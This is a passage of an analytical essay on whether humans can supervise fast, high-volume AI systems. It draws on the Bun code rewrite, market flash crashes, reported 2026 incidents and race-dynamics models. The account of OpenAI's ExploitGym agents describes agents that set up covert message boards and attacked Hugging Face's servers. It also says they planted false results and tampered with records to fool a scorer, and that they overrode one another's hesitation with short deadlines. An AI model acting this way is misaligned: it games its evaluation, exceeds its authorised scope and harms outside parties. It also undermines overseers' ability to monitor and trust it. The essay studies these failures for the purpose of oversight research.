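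These experiments involved beginners using a new tool, so they do not show that experts lose skills they already have. But experts may stop using those skills. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues increasingly depended on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looked at raw code any more. If a model misled him about what the code did, he would have no reason to look at it unless he had already noticed that something was wrong.

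### A million lines in 11 days

One programming project shows how far AI output can exceed what people can read, and how much they can check without reading it. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in a programming language called Zig and wanted to move it to another, Rust. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he did much of the conversion with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore had unusual access to the technology and an interest in its success.

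The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the code among 64 copies of Claude, which converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in about two days. Each change went through two reviews intended to find fault with it. At first, none of the new code would compile into a program that a computer could run, so Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the whole job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

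*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's public history, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust and 6,755 recorded changes, which came about nine seconds apart in the main phase. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 63 working weeks to read the result once. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 195 such reviewers reading simultaneously, so the adversarial reviewers were almost certainly not people.

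Yet the new version seems to work. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any the project had officially released. This supports the claim that the new code was in use, but it doesn't show that the code is free of faults.

Converting a program is unusually well suited to automatic checking because the old version already defines the correct results. Developers can run the same tests on both versions and look only at the differences. The compiler also checks every line at machine speed, and fatigue doesn't make its checks less reliable, as it can with a human reviewer. People can therefore supervise such work without reading most of it, if they understand the tests.

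However, the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and the compiler's guarantees have gaps. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", and the compiler does not guarantee that these blocks use memory correctly. According to *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, one part of the project consisted of 255 changes to remove such blocks. A new product would be harder to check than a conversion, because people would first have to decide what it should do and would have no old version to compare it with.

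### When the work is hard to judge

So far, reviewers have been able to recognise a mistake if they looked at it for long enough. They can still do this with a moderately smarter system, but it takes longer. If subtler changes took the 20 reviewers 30 minutes each instead of five, they would check 0.7% of them rather than 4%. Better quality can therefore weaken supervision in the same way as greater speed, and the two effects multiply. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work is beyond expert understanding. That is probably right, but experts will run short of time sooner if each piece takes them longer to understand.

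Some work is hard to judge even when it is easy to read. Anyone can see that a contract is well written and covers the agreed points, but noticing a missing clause may take more legal skill than writing the rest. If a mathematical proof is written so that a computer can check it, however, the reader doesn't need to be as clever as the writer. Much of what organisations want from AI, such as business strategies and safety assessments, is more like the contract than the proof.

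A reviewer who is less able than the system also has trouble knowing when to overrule it. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, an expert answers them correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 14% of the questions, and the system will be right in about two thirds of those cases. An expert who always overrules the system lowers the accuracy from 95% to 90%, while one who always defers to it leaves the accuracy unchanged. To improve on the system, the expert has to recognize in which disagreements it is wrong, and that may require the ability in which the system is better.

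A human expert can add a great deal when they know things the AI system does not, such as what a customer really wants. But if the expert and the system tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on many wrong answers and neither will catch the errors. Gaube and colleagues describe the ideal as people stepping in when the system is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right, so that the two together achieve more than either could alone. They rank this as the most demanding form of oversight, above taking over from a failed system and spotting individual errors.

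Having enough time for one decision does not help much if others come due in the meantime. For example, an AI system might propose one improvement an hour to the control software of an electricity grid. Each would save money, but a team of engineers would need two weeks to establish whether it was safe. By the time they understood the first proposal, another 336 would have arrived, and some of them would depend on it. The engineers could refuse every change they did not yet understand, but they would then get one improvement every two weeks from a system that could offer 24 a day.

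## What happened when machines acted before their supervisors could respond?

Machines have already done serious damage before their supervisors could respond. The clearest cases come from financial markets, where the machines were simple trading programs, and from tests of AI agents in the summer of 2026. Speed was never the only cause. We can judge how much it contributed by asking whether anyone would have stopped the same system in time, with the same fault and the same supervisors, if it had worked ten times more slowly.

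### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4 billion. The value of these contracts rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of American shares. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings. The program sold contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going. Fast trading firms were buying contracts and selling them on to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and so made the program sell more.

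The sale began at 2:32 p.m. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an account of the official report in the trade publication FOW. By then, standing orders to buy SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. In the last four and a half minutes of that period, the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5%.

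Traders could see the fall as it happened but not its cause. The regulators' staff published their full explanation on 30 September, almost five months later.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to recover. Drum (2010), a journalist at Mother Jones, wrote, "This stuff isn't even happening at human speeds anymore."

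The five-second pause helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving buyers a chance to return. It was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong with the market. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. It sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, at more than twice its earlier rate, yet prices rose. Heavy selling alone was therefore not enough to cause the crash. The earlier selling did so much damage because other buyers had withdrawn and fast traders were passing the contracts among themselves.

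Many individual shares collapsed in price shortly afterwards, and a few sold for a cent. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

An earlier sale by the same firm shows roughly what a slower system would have done. The regulators found that the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. In May 2010 it sold the same number in about 20 minutes. Speed probably explains much of the difference in outcome, but it cannot explain all of it, because the earlier programs also responded to price, and worries about Greece had already made the market nervous on 6 May.

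### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American firm that carried out share orders for other brokers' customers, used an automatic router to split orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. On 1 August 2012, the router was processing 212 small orders. Knight had put new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where the orders activated an old program that kept buying and selling without recording that it had already filled them.

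The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. That is about 1,500 trades a second, and about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight first announced a loss of $440 million, but the SEC put the eventual loss at more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened and before any of this money was at risk, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, explains that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

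Soon after the market opened, staff knew that something was wrong but not what. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, notes that Knight went on sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. The firm's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to its order system, so the orders did not stop automatically when losses passed a limit. In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new software from the seven servers on which it worked properly, which made things worse because the old program then started there too. The trading continued until they stopped the router.

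If the router had been ten times slower and the staff no faster, Knight would have lost about $46 million in the same 45 minutes, and probably less, because smaller trades move prices less. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the actual loss took the company to the edge of bankruptcy. Speed explains why an ordinary installation mistake almost destroyed the company, but not why the mistake happened or why the e-mails went unread, since staff had about twice as long to act on them as the disaster lasted.

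### Price jumps shorter than a human response

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched share prices for much shorter events. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of their 2013 journal paper, reports 18,520 extreme price movements between 2006 and 2011, or 12 to 15 per trading day across the market. Each lasted less than a second and a half. The researchers argue that the market changes character below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes. Extreme movements become frequent at these timescales, and the researchers infer that people have dropped out and machines are trading only with one another.

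A person who reacts in a quarter of a second could press a button during a 650-millisecond crash, but would not have time to work out whether they should. Nobody stopped these events, and each was over before a supervisor could have understood it. Researchers needed detailed trading records to count them afterwards.

At a tenth of the speed, a 650-millisecond crash would last six and a half seconds, which is long enough to notice but hardly long enough to understand. At a hundredth of the speed, it would last about a minute, and an alert trader might stop a faulty program. Speed fully explains why people could not intervene, but it is a weaker explanation of why the jumps occurred. A single large order, even one placed by a person, can use up the available offers in an instant, so a very short movement does not prove that machines were reacting to one another. The number of jumps also does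 not show how much anyone lost.

None of these trading programs was intelligent. Each followed rules that its owner could have understood beforehand, and the losses were limited because exchanges could cancel trades and Knight could lose no more than it had. The AI agents of 2026, by contrast, worked out methods that nobody had given them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Stuck agents rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one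 another in an internal store of software packages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent posted the first message on the main board late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

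On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on them. About 700 agents joined the attack, most of them within hours. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

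The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute for the whole group, a rate human hackers with ordinary tools could match. They would find it much harder to assemble hundreds of skilled colleagues who never slept, read the same message board and changed jobs within hours. About ten hours after starting the main board, one agent passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the successor began assigning work to others.

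People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the breach.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was | About six weeks |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Two weeks |
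| 4–5 July | The package store crashed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July | Six days |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's staff had the authority, the means and six weeks to stop the tests. The company also had most of the information, but the people who saw the message boards did not decide whether testing could continue.

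Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on the 16th. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On the 19th, eight days after the breach began, an alarm at OpenAI led staff to the agents, which were by then breaking into the company's own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

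OpenAI's supervision did not stop the attack. Activity fell sharply at about 1:30 a.m. (UTC) on 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. METR does not know why. Hugging Face's lockout the next day ended the remaining activity. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests after the alarm on the 19th and had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models by the 23rd. But they found and shut down another version on the 29th, so switching everything off took ten days.

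The outcome would probably have been the same with a slower system. About 65 hours passed between the first message on the main board and when an agent could run commands at Hugging Face. At a tenth of the speed, this would have taken 27 days. But OpenAI's leaders had already gone 39 days, from the late-May sightings to the crash of the package store, without grasping what the agents were doing. The agents' heavy traffic also helped expose them by crashing the store and setting off an investigation, so slower agents might have gone unnoticed for longer.

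Better monitoring might have been enough at the agents' actual speed. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI is assessing its own product, and it improved the monitors used in its investigation with hindsight. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June the on-call staff had let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

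The tests also ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its public products. In a later experiment, those instructions and the surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Giving the agents impossible tasks was another mistake, though not a deliberate one. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

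Speed and numbers mattered more when people tried to understand the incident. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 27 years of full-time work to read them once. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. METR thinks a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in that time. This part of the incident fits Wiener's worry that understanding would come too late.

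### What the agents were trying to do

According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours of starting the main board how to produce the data that each task asked for. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the data in the approved way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked. Early reports, including The Decoder's, had said instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

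OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The agents could have handed in what they had and passed.

METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. Still, the results fit what people saw at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

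The agents' behavior can be explained without an awakening. They were pursuing a good score, as their training had encouraged, and they were wrong about how to get it. Exclamations in their writing, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", are poor evidence of feeling because models learn to write from human text. The agents' false belief about the scorer also suggests moderate ability rather than superintelligence.

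Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

Haste weakened the agents' checks on one another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought the next step would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. METR found an agent that gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. When nobody replied, it went ahead. As with approvals from tired human reviewers, a procedure existed but nobody had time to object.

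Some agents also acted deceptively. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and agents planted false results in at least 96 transcripts. The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they said it was to fool the automatic scorer. Signs that they wanted to deceive people were rare and fairly weak. The clearest were misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

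This evidence favours the simple explanation, but it cannot exclude hidden aims. Skilful tampering would be harder to find. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied. Its investigation also did not cover the period after 13 July, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

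Hidden aims would be a separate problem from speed, and extra time would do little to counter them. In July, however, most of the agents' written reasoning clearly showed what they were doing, and the main failure was that nobody was reading it.

### A response within an hour

On 28 July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute ended its runs within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. This case is a better test of how speed matters when supervisors are paying attention. OpenAI had taken eight days to notice anything after the breach began. The difference was probably due more to monitoring than to the agents' speed. METR cites the institute's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's research model.

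Even so, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had already acted on the live internet without permission. The hour starts when staff noticed the transfers, so it excludes anything the agents did earlier. If the agents worked ten times as fast as a person, they could also have done up to ten hours of human work while staff were shutting them down, compared with up to one hour at human speed. Speed therefore explains more here than at OpenAI, though it explains how far the agents could get rather than why they left the test.

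Even a prompt response might not have prevented all harm. About 8% of the runs went wrong. If runs go wrong independently at that rate, the chance that at least one will is 57% for ten simultaneous runs and almost 99% for 50. Staff who respond within an hour can keep such an episode short, but they cannot take back a message an agent has sent or a file others have copied.

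## Why would an organisation deploy a system it cannot supervise?

Supervision takes time and money. If a company's agents wait for people to approve their work, a rival whose agents do not wait can deliver sooner and charge less. This competition could lead companies to drop supervision even if they would all rather keep it.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether to pay people to supervise its AI system. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's profit first.

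| | B supervises | B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **A supervises** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops supervision** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B supervises its system, firm A earns 3 by supervising its own and 4 by dropping supervision. If B has dropped supervision, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. So A earns more by dropping supervision whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither firm is careless or underestimates the danger.

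Accident costs can reverse this result. Suppose a firm that drops supervision can expect accidents to cost it *c* a year. It then earns 4 − *c* against a rival that supervises and 2 − *c* against one that does not, compared with 3 and 1 if it keeps supervision. Keeping supervision is better in both cases if *c* is more than 1. A 5% yearly chance of an accident that costs the firm $30 million would be enough, because it makes the expected cost $1.5 million a year. But if customers bore two thirds of the damage, the firm's expected cost would be only $500,000, and it would drop supervision.

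Making firms pay for the damage they cause does less to deter very large accidents, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A 1% yearly chance of doing $500 million of damage is an expected loss of $5 million a year. A firm worth $50 million would bear only $500,000 of that.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a different penalty, in which customers may find out that a firm has skipped safety precautions and refuse to buy its product. With the payoffs in the table, a firm whose rival supervises would keep supervision if the chance of exposure were above 25%, because at 25% the expected payoff from dropping it falls from 4 to 3, the same as for keeping it. If its rival had dropped supervision, the chance would have to be above 50%. Between 25% and 50%, each firm does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects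 its rival to do.

Firms also compete over many rounds. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, and each firm supervises until it notices that the other has stopped, then drops supervision for good. A firm that secretly stops earns 4 a month until its rival notices and 2 a month afterwards. If it values each month's profit at a fraction *δ* of the previous month's, and the rival takes *L* months to notice, cheating is unprofitable as long as *δ*^*L* is at least one half. With *δ* at 0.9, the firms can sustain supervision if a rival notices cheating within six months, but not if it takes seven.

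### Races to build more capable AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

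If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and with enmity *e*, winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε*/*n* to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with *μ*, because taking risks gains a team less when skill matters more.

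The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. In the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) similarly warns that if a developer publishes the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, competitors may learn that they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

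Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a constant rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the only stable outcome is "pacing", in which the leader stops at some point and waits. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

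The two models' results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. A team can then use information to decide how much risk to take, but not to respond to a rival. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to the current situation. The older model would fit better if companies came to believe that one final project would decide the outcome.

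A "low" risk in Fudenberg and Koh's sense can still be alarming. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if they pace, and racing carries a constant risk of disaster. Both firms expect to earn more from racing for ever than from pacing for ever as long as the risk is below 5% a year. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in three. This calculation counts only the firms' lost profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of risk.

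There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Choosing the unsafe option more often increased a player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, or that attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

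A later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that they responded to their opponents. In its fullest versions, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds that a participant would choose unsafely by 80% to 90%. Participants who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks than those who were ahead, but the effect was weak and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The title therefore claims more than the data show. The response to opponents is better supported, and it resembles the case in which each firm does best by copying the other.

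*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the payoffs of this experiment. Before any setback, each player earns 1.0 a round if both play safe and 2.0 if both play unsafe. Unlike the firms in the prisoner's dilemma, these players would gain immediately if both abandoned safety. An industry with such payoffs would have little reason to ask for a rule against unsafe play, especially if outsiders bore most of the harm.

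### Profit, fear of falling behind and defence

A firm may drop supervision to earn more or to avoid losing what it already has. In the two-firm game, the profit motive is the rise in a firm's payoff from 3 to 4 if it stops supervising while the other firm continues, and the fear motive is the rise from 1 to 2 if it stops when the other firm has too. A rule that binds both firms removes the fear that the other will stop supervising, but not the temptation to cheat for profit, so someone still has to enforce it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the contest between developers from two other sources of pressure, which are the danger that each developer creates for others and impatience for future rewards, which even a company with no rivals would feel.

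High-frequency trading shows how the pursuit of profit can turn into fear of falling behind. The E-Mini contract and the fund SPY track the same index, so when the price of one moves, the other soon follows. A trader who is quick enough can buy or sell the second at its old price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed traders needed, and by 2011 a firm that kept its 2005 equipment would have been too slow for most of these opportunities.

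Sandberg cites an estimate that a one-millisecond advantage in trading could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He also describes how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years before, apparently because trading programs treated the tweet as current news. Checking it would have taken too long. Once prices were moving, a trader could also lose money by acting on the truth while everyone else acted on the mistake.

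Budish and his colleagues blame the design of the market. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is first by the smallest margin can take all the profit. If an exchange collected orders and held an auction every tenth of a second, tiny speed advantages would be worth much less. On this account, the traders' fear is reasonable but results from a rule that people could change.

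Fear of falling behind also affects governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that investors depend on speed too. It cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs revenue to pay for them, whatever its rivals do.

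Defence is a third motive, and agreements between competitors do little to remove it. If an intruder's software can spread through a network in minutes, a security team that takes an hour to approve each countermeasure will usually act too late. The team could let its own software block traffic and disconnect machines without human approval. Criminals will not agree to attack more slowly, so returning to manual approval would be risky.

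The defensive software can then do damage itself. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Its customers had let such updates install automatically because new attacks spread quickly, and many had no chance to test this one first.

Armed forces have the same reason to automate, and each side can mistake the other's defensive moves for an attack. Suppose two countries each have an automated system with five alert levels, set to go one level above the other country's. If every response takes ten seconds, a single false alarm will bring both systems to the highest level in 50 seconds. If leaders took 20 minutes to consider each step, they would have an hour and 40 minutes to discover the mistake.

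Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing in 2021 for the American security think tank CNAS, warn that commanders may hand operations to machines because competition seems to require it, and then lose control of escalation. Chinese scholars have used the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people, and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related worry about "flash wars", by analogy with the flash crash of May 2010. The analogy understates the problem in one respect, because the exchange could stop trading during the crash, but no institution has the power to stop two armies.

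RAND examined this possibility in a wargame for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. This suggests another reason to give up supervision deliberately, since a threat is more convincing if the person making it can no longer hold back. The study predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. It describes itself as exploratory, and a wargame shows what experienced people might do rather than how often real forces would do it.

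### Permanent loss without a seizure of power

In all these cases, people could in principle take control back after the damage. In 2021, Andrew Critch described how they might lose that ability without any machine seizing power. In his story, companies buy software to help their managers and later to replace them. The automated companies decide faster, so they outcompete the others and increasingly trade with each other. At first, people enjoy cheap goods. By the time they realise the companies are using up resources people need to live, such as clean water and air, nobody can shut the companies down, because they are too well protected and too closely involved in meeting people's basic needs.

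Critch called this network of companies a "production web". If one company stopped out of concern for the consequences, others would take over its business, much as in the two-firm game a rival takes the customers of the firm that keeps supervision. Making each company's software more obedient would not solve this problem if obedience meant maximising that company's profits.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed a broader mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the work, institutions lose much of this reason to consider people's wishes. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people's work and spending. A general strike that halved the revenue from these taxes would cost the government 35% of its total revenue.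 If automated companies later paid most of the taxes and the people's share fell to 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in several areas at once. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. AI also produces a growing share of culture. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depends on democratic participation. Losses of human influence in one area can cause losses in another, for example if owners of automated companies use their wealth to obtain laws that favour further automation. People could eventually have too little influence to reverse the process, even if each system did what its owner asked.

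The speed of automation matters because people need time to protect their influence while they still have it. If automation took 50 years, voters could respond at a dozen or so elections and new institutions could develop, but if it took five, there might be only one or two elections before workers lost most of their bargaining power.

Jedlička criticises this account because almost everything in it reinforces the trend. In the account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have often resisted technologies and changed how others used them. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise long before it could do so. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from the technology itself.

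This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but it is less effective as reassurance, because strikes and boycotts work only while institutions need workers and customers. Opposition would therefore have a much better chance early than late. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison. Some political scientists argue that governments that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, but Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

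The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also objects that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden AI takeover, gives people time to understand it and respond. It adds that AI that shares people's aims could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent leaders, so handing decisions to it might increase people's effective control, and refusing to do so could even be a grave mistake. Whether this helps everyone depends on whose aims the AI shares. A system serving a company's owners might alert them that the public was losing influence, but the owners might benefit from that loss.

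### Does competition really force companies?

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is good evidence of competitive pressure. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new position resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may wait but a firm that is behind always races. If every company followed this policy and none had a clear lead, none would pause.

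Yet companies did pause later that year. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round another network restriction, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use that gave them access to tools.

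According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a counterexample to the claim that competition forces companies to deploy systems they cannot supervise. Google announced a new frontier model two days later, so OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to wait.

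The August pauses are weaker counterexamples. They were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it gave up little of its position. They also came after an accident had made the danger obvious. In the two-firm game, a company shows restraint once it expects accidents to harm it more than dropping supervision would benefit it. The pauses don't show that companies would stop for a year, or stop because of a danger that had not yet caused them any trouble.

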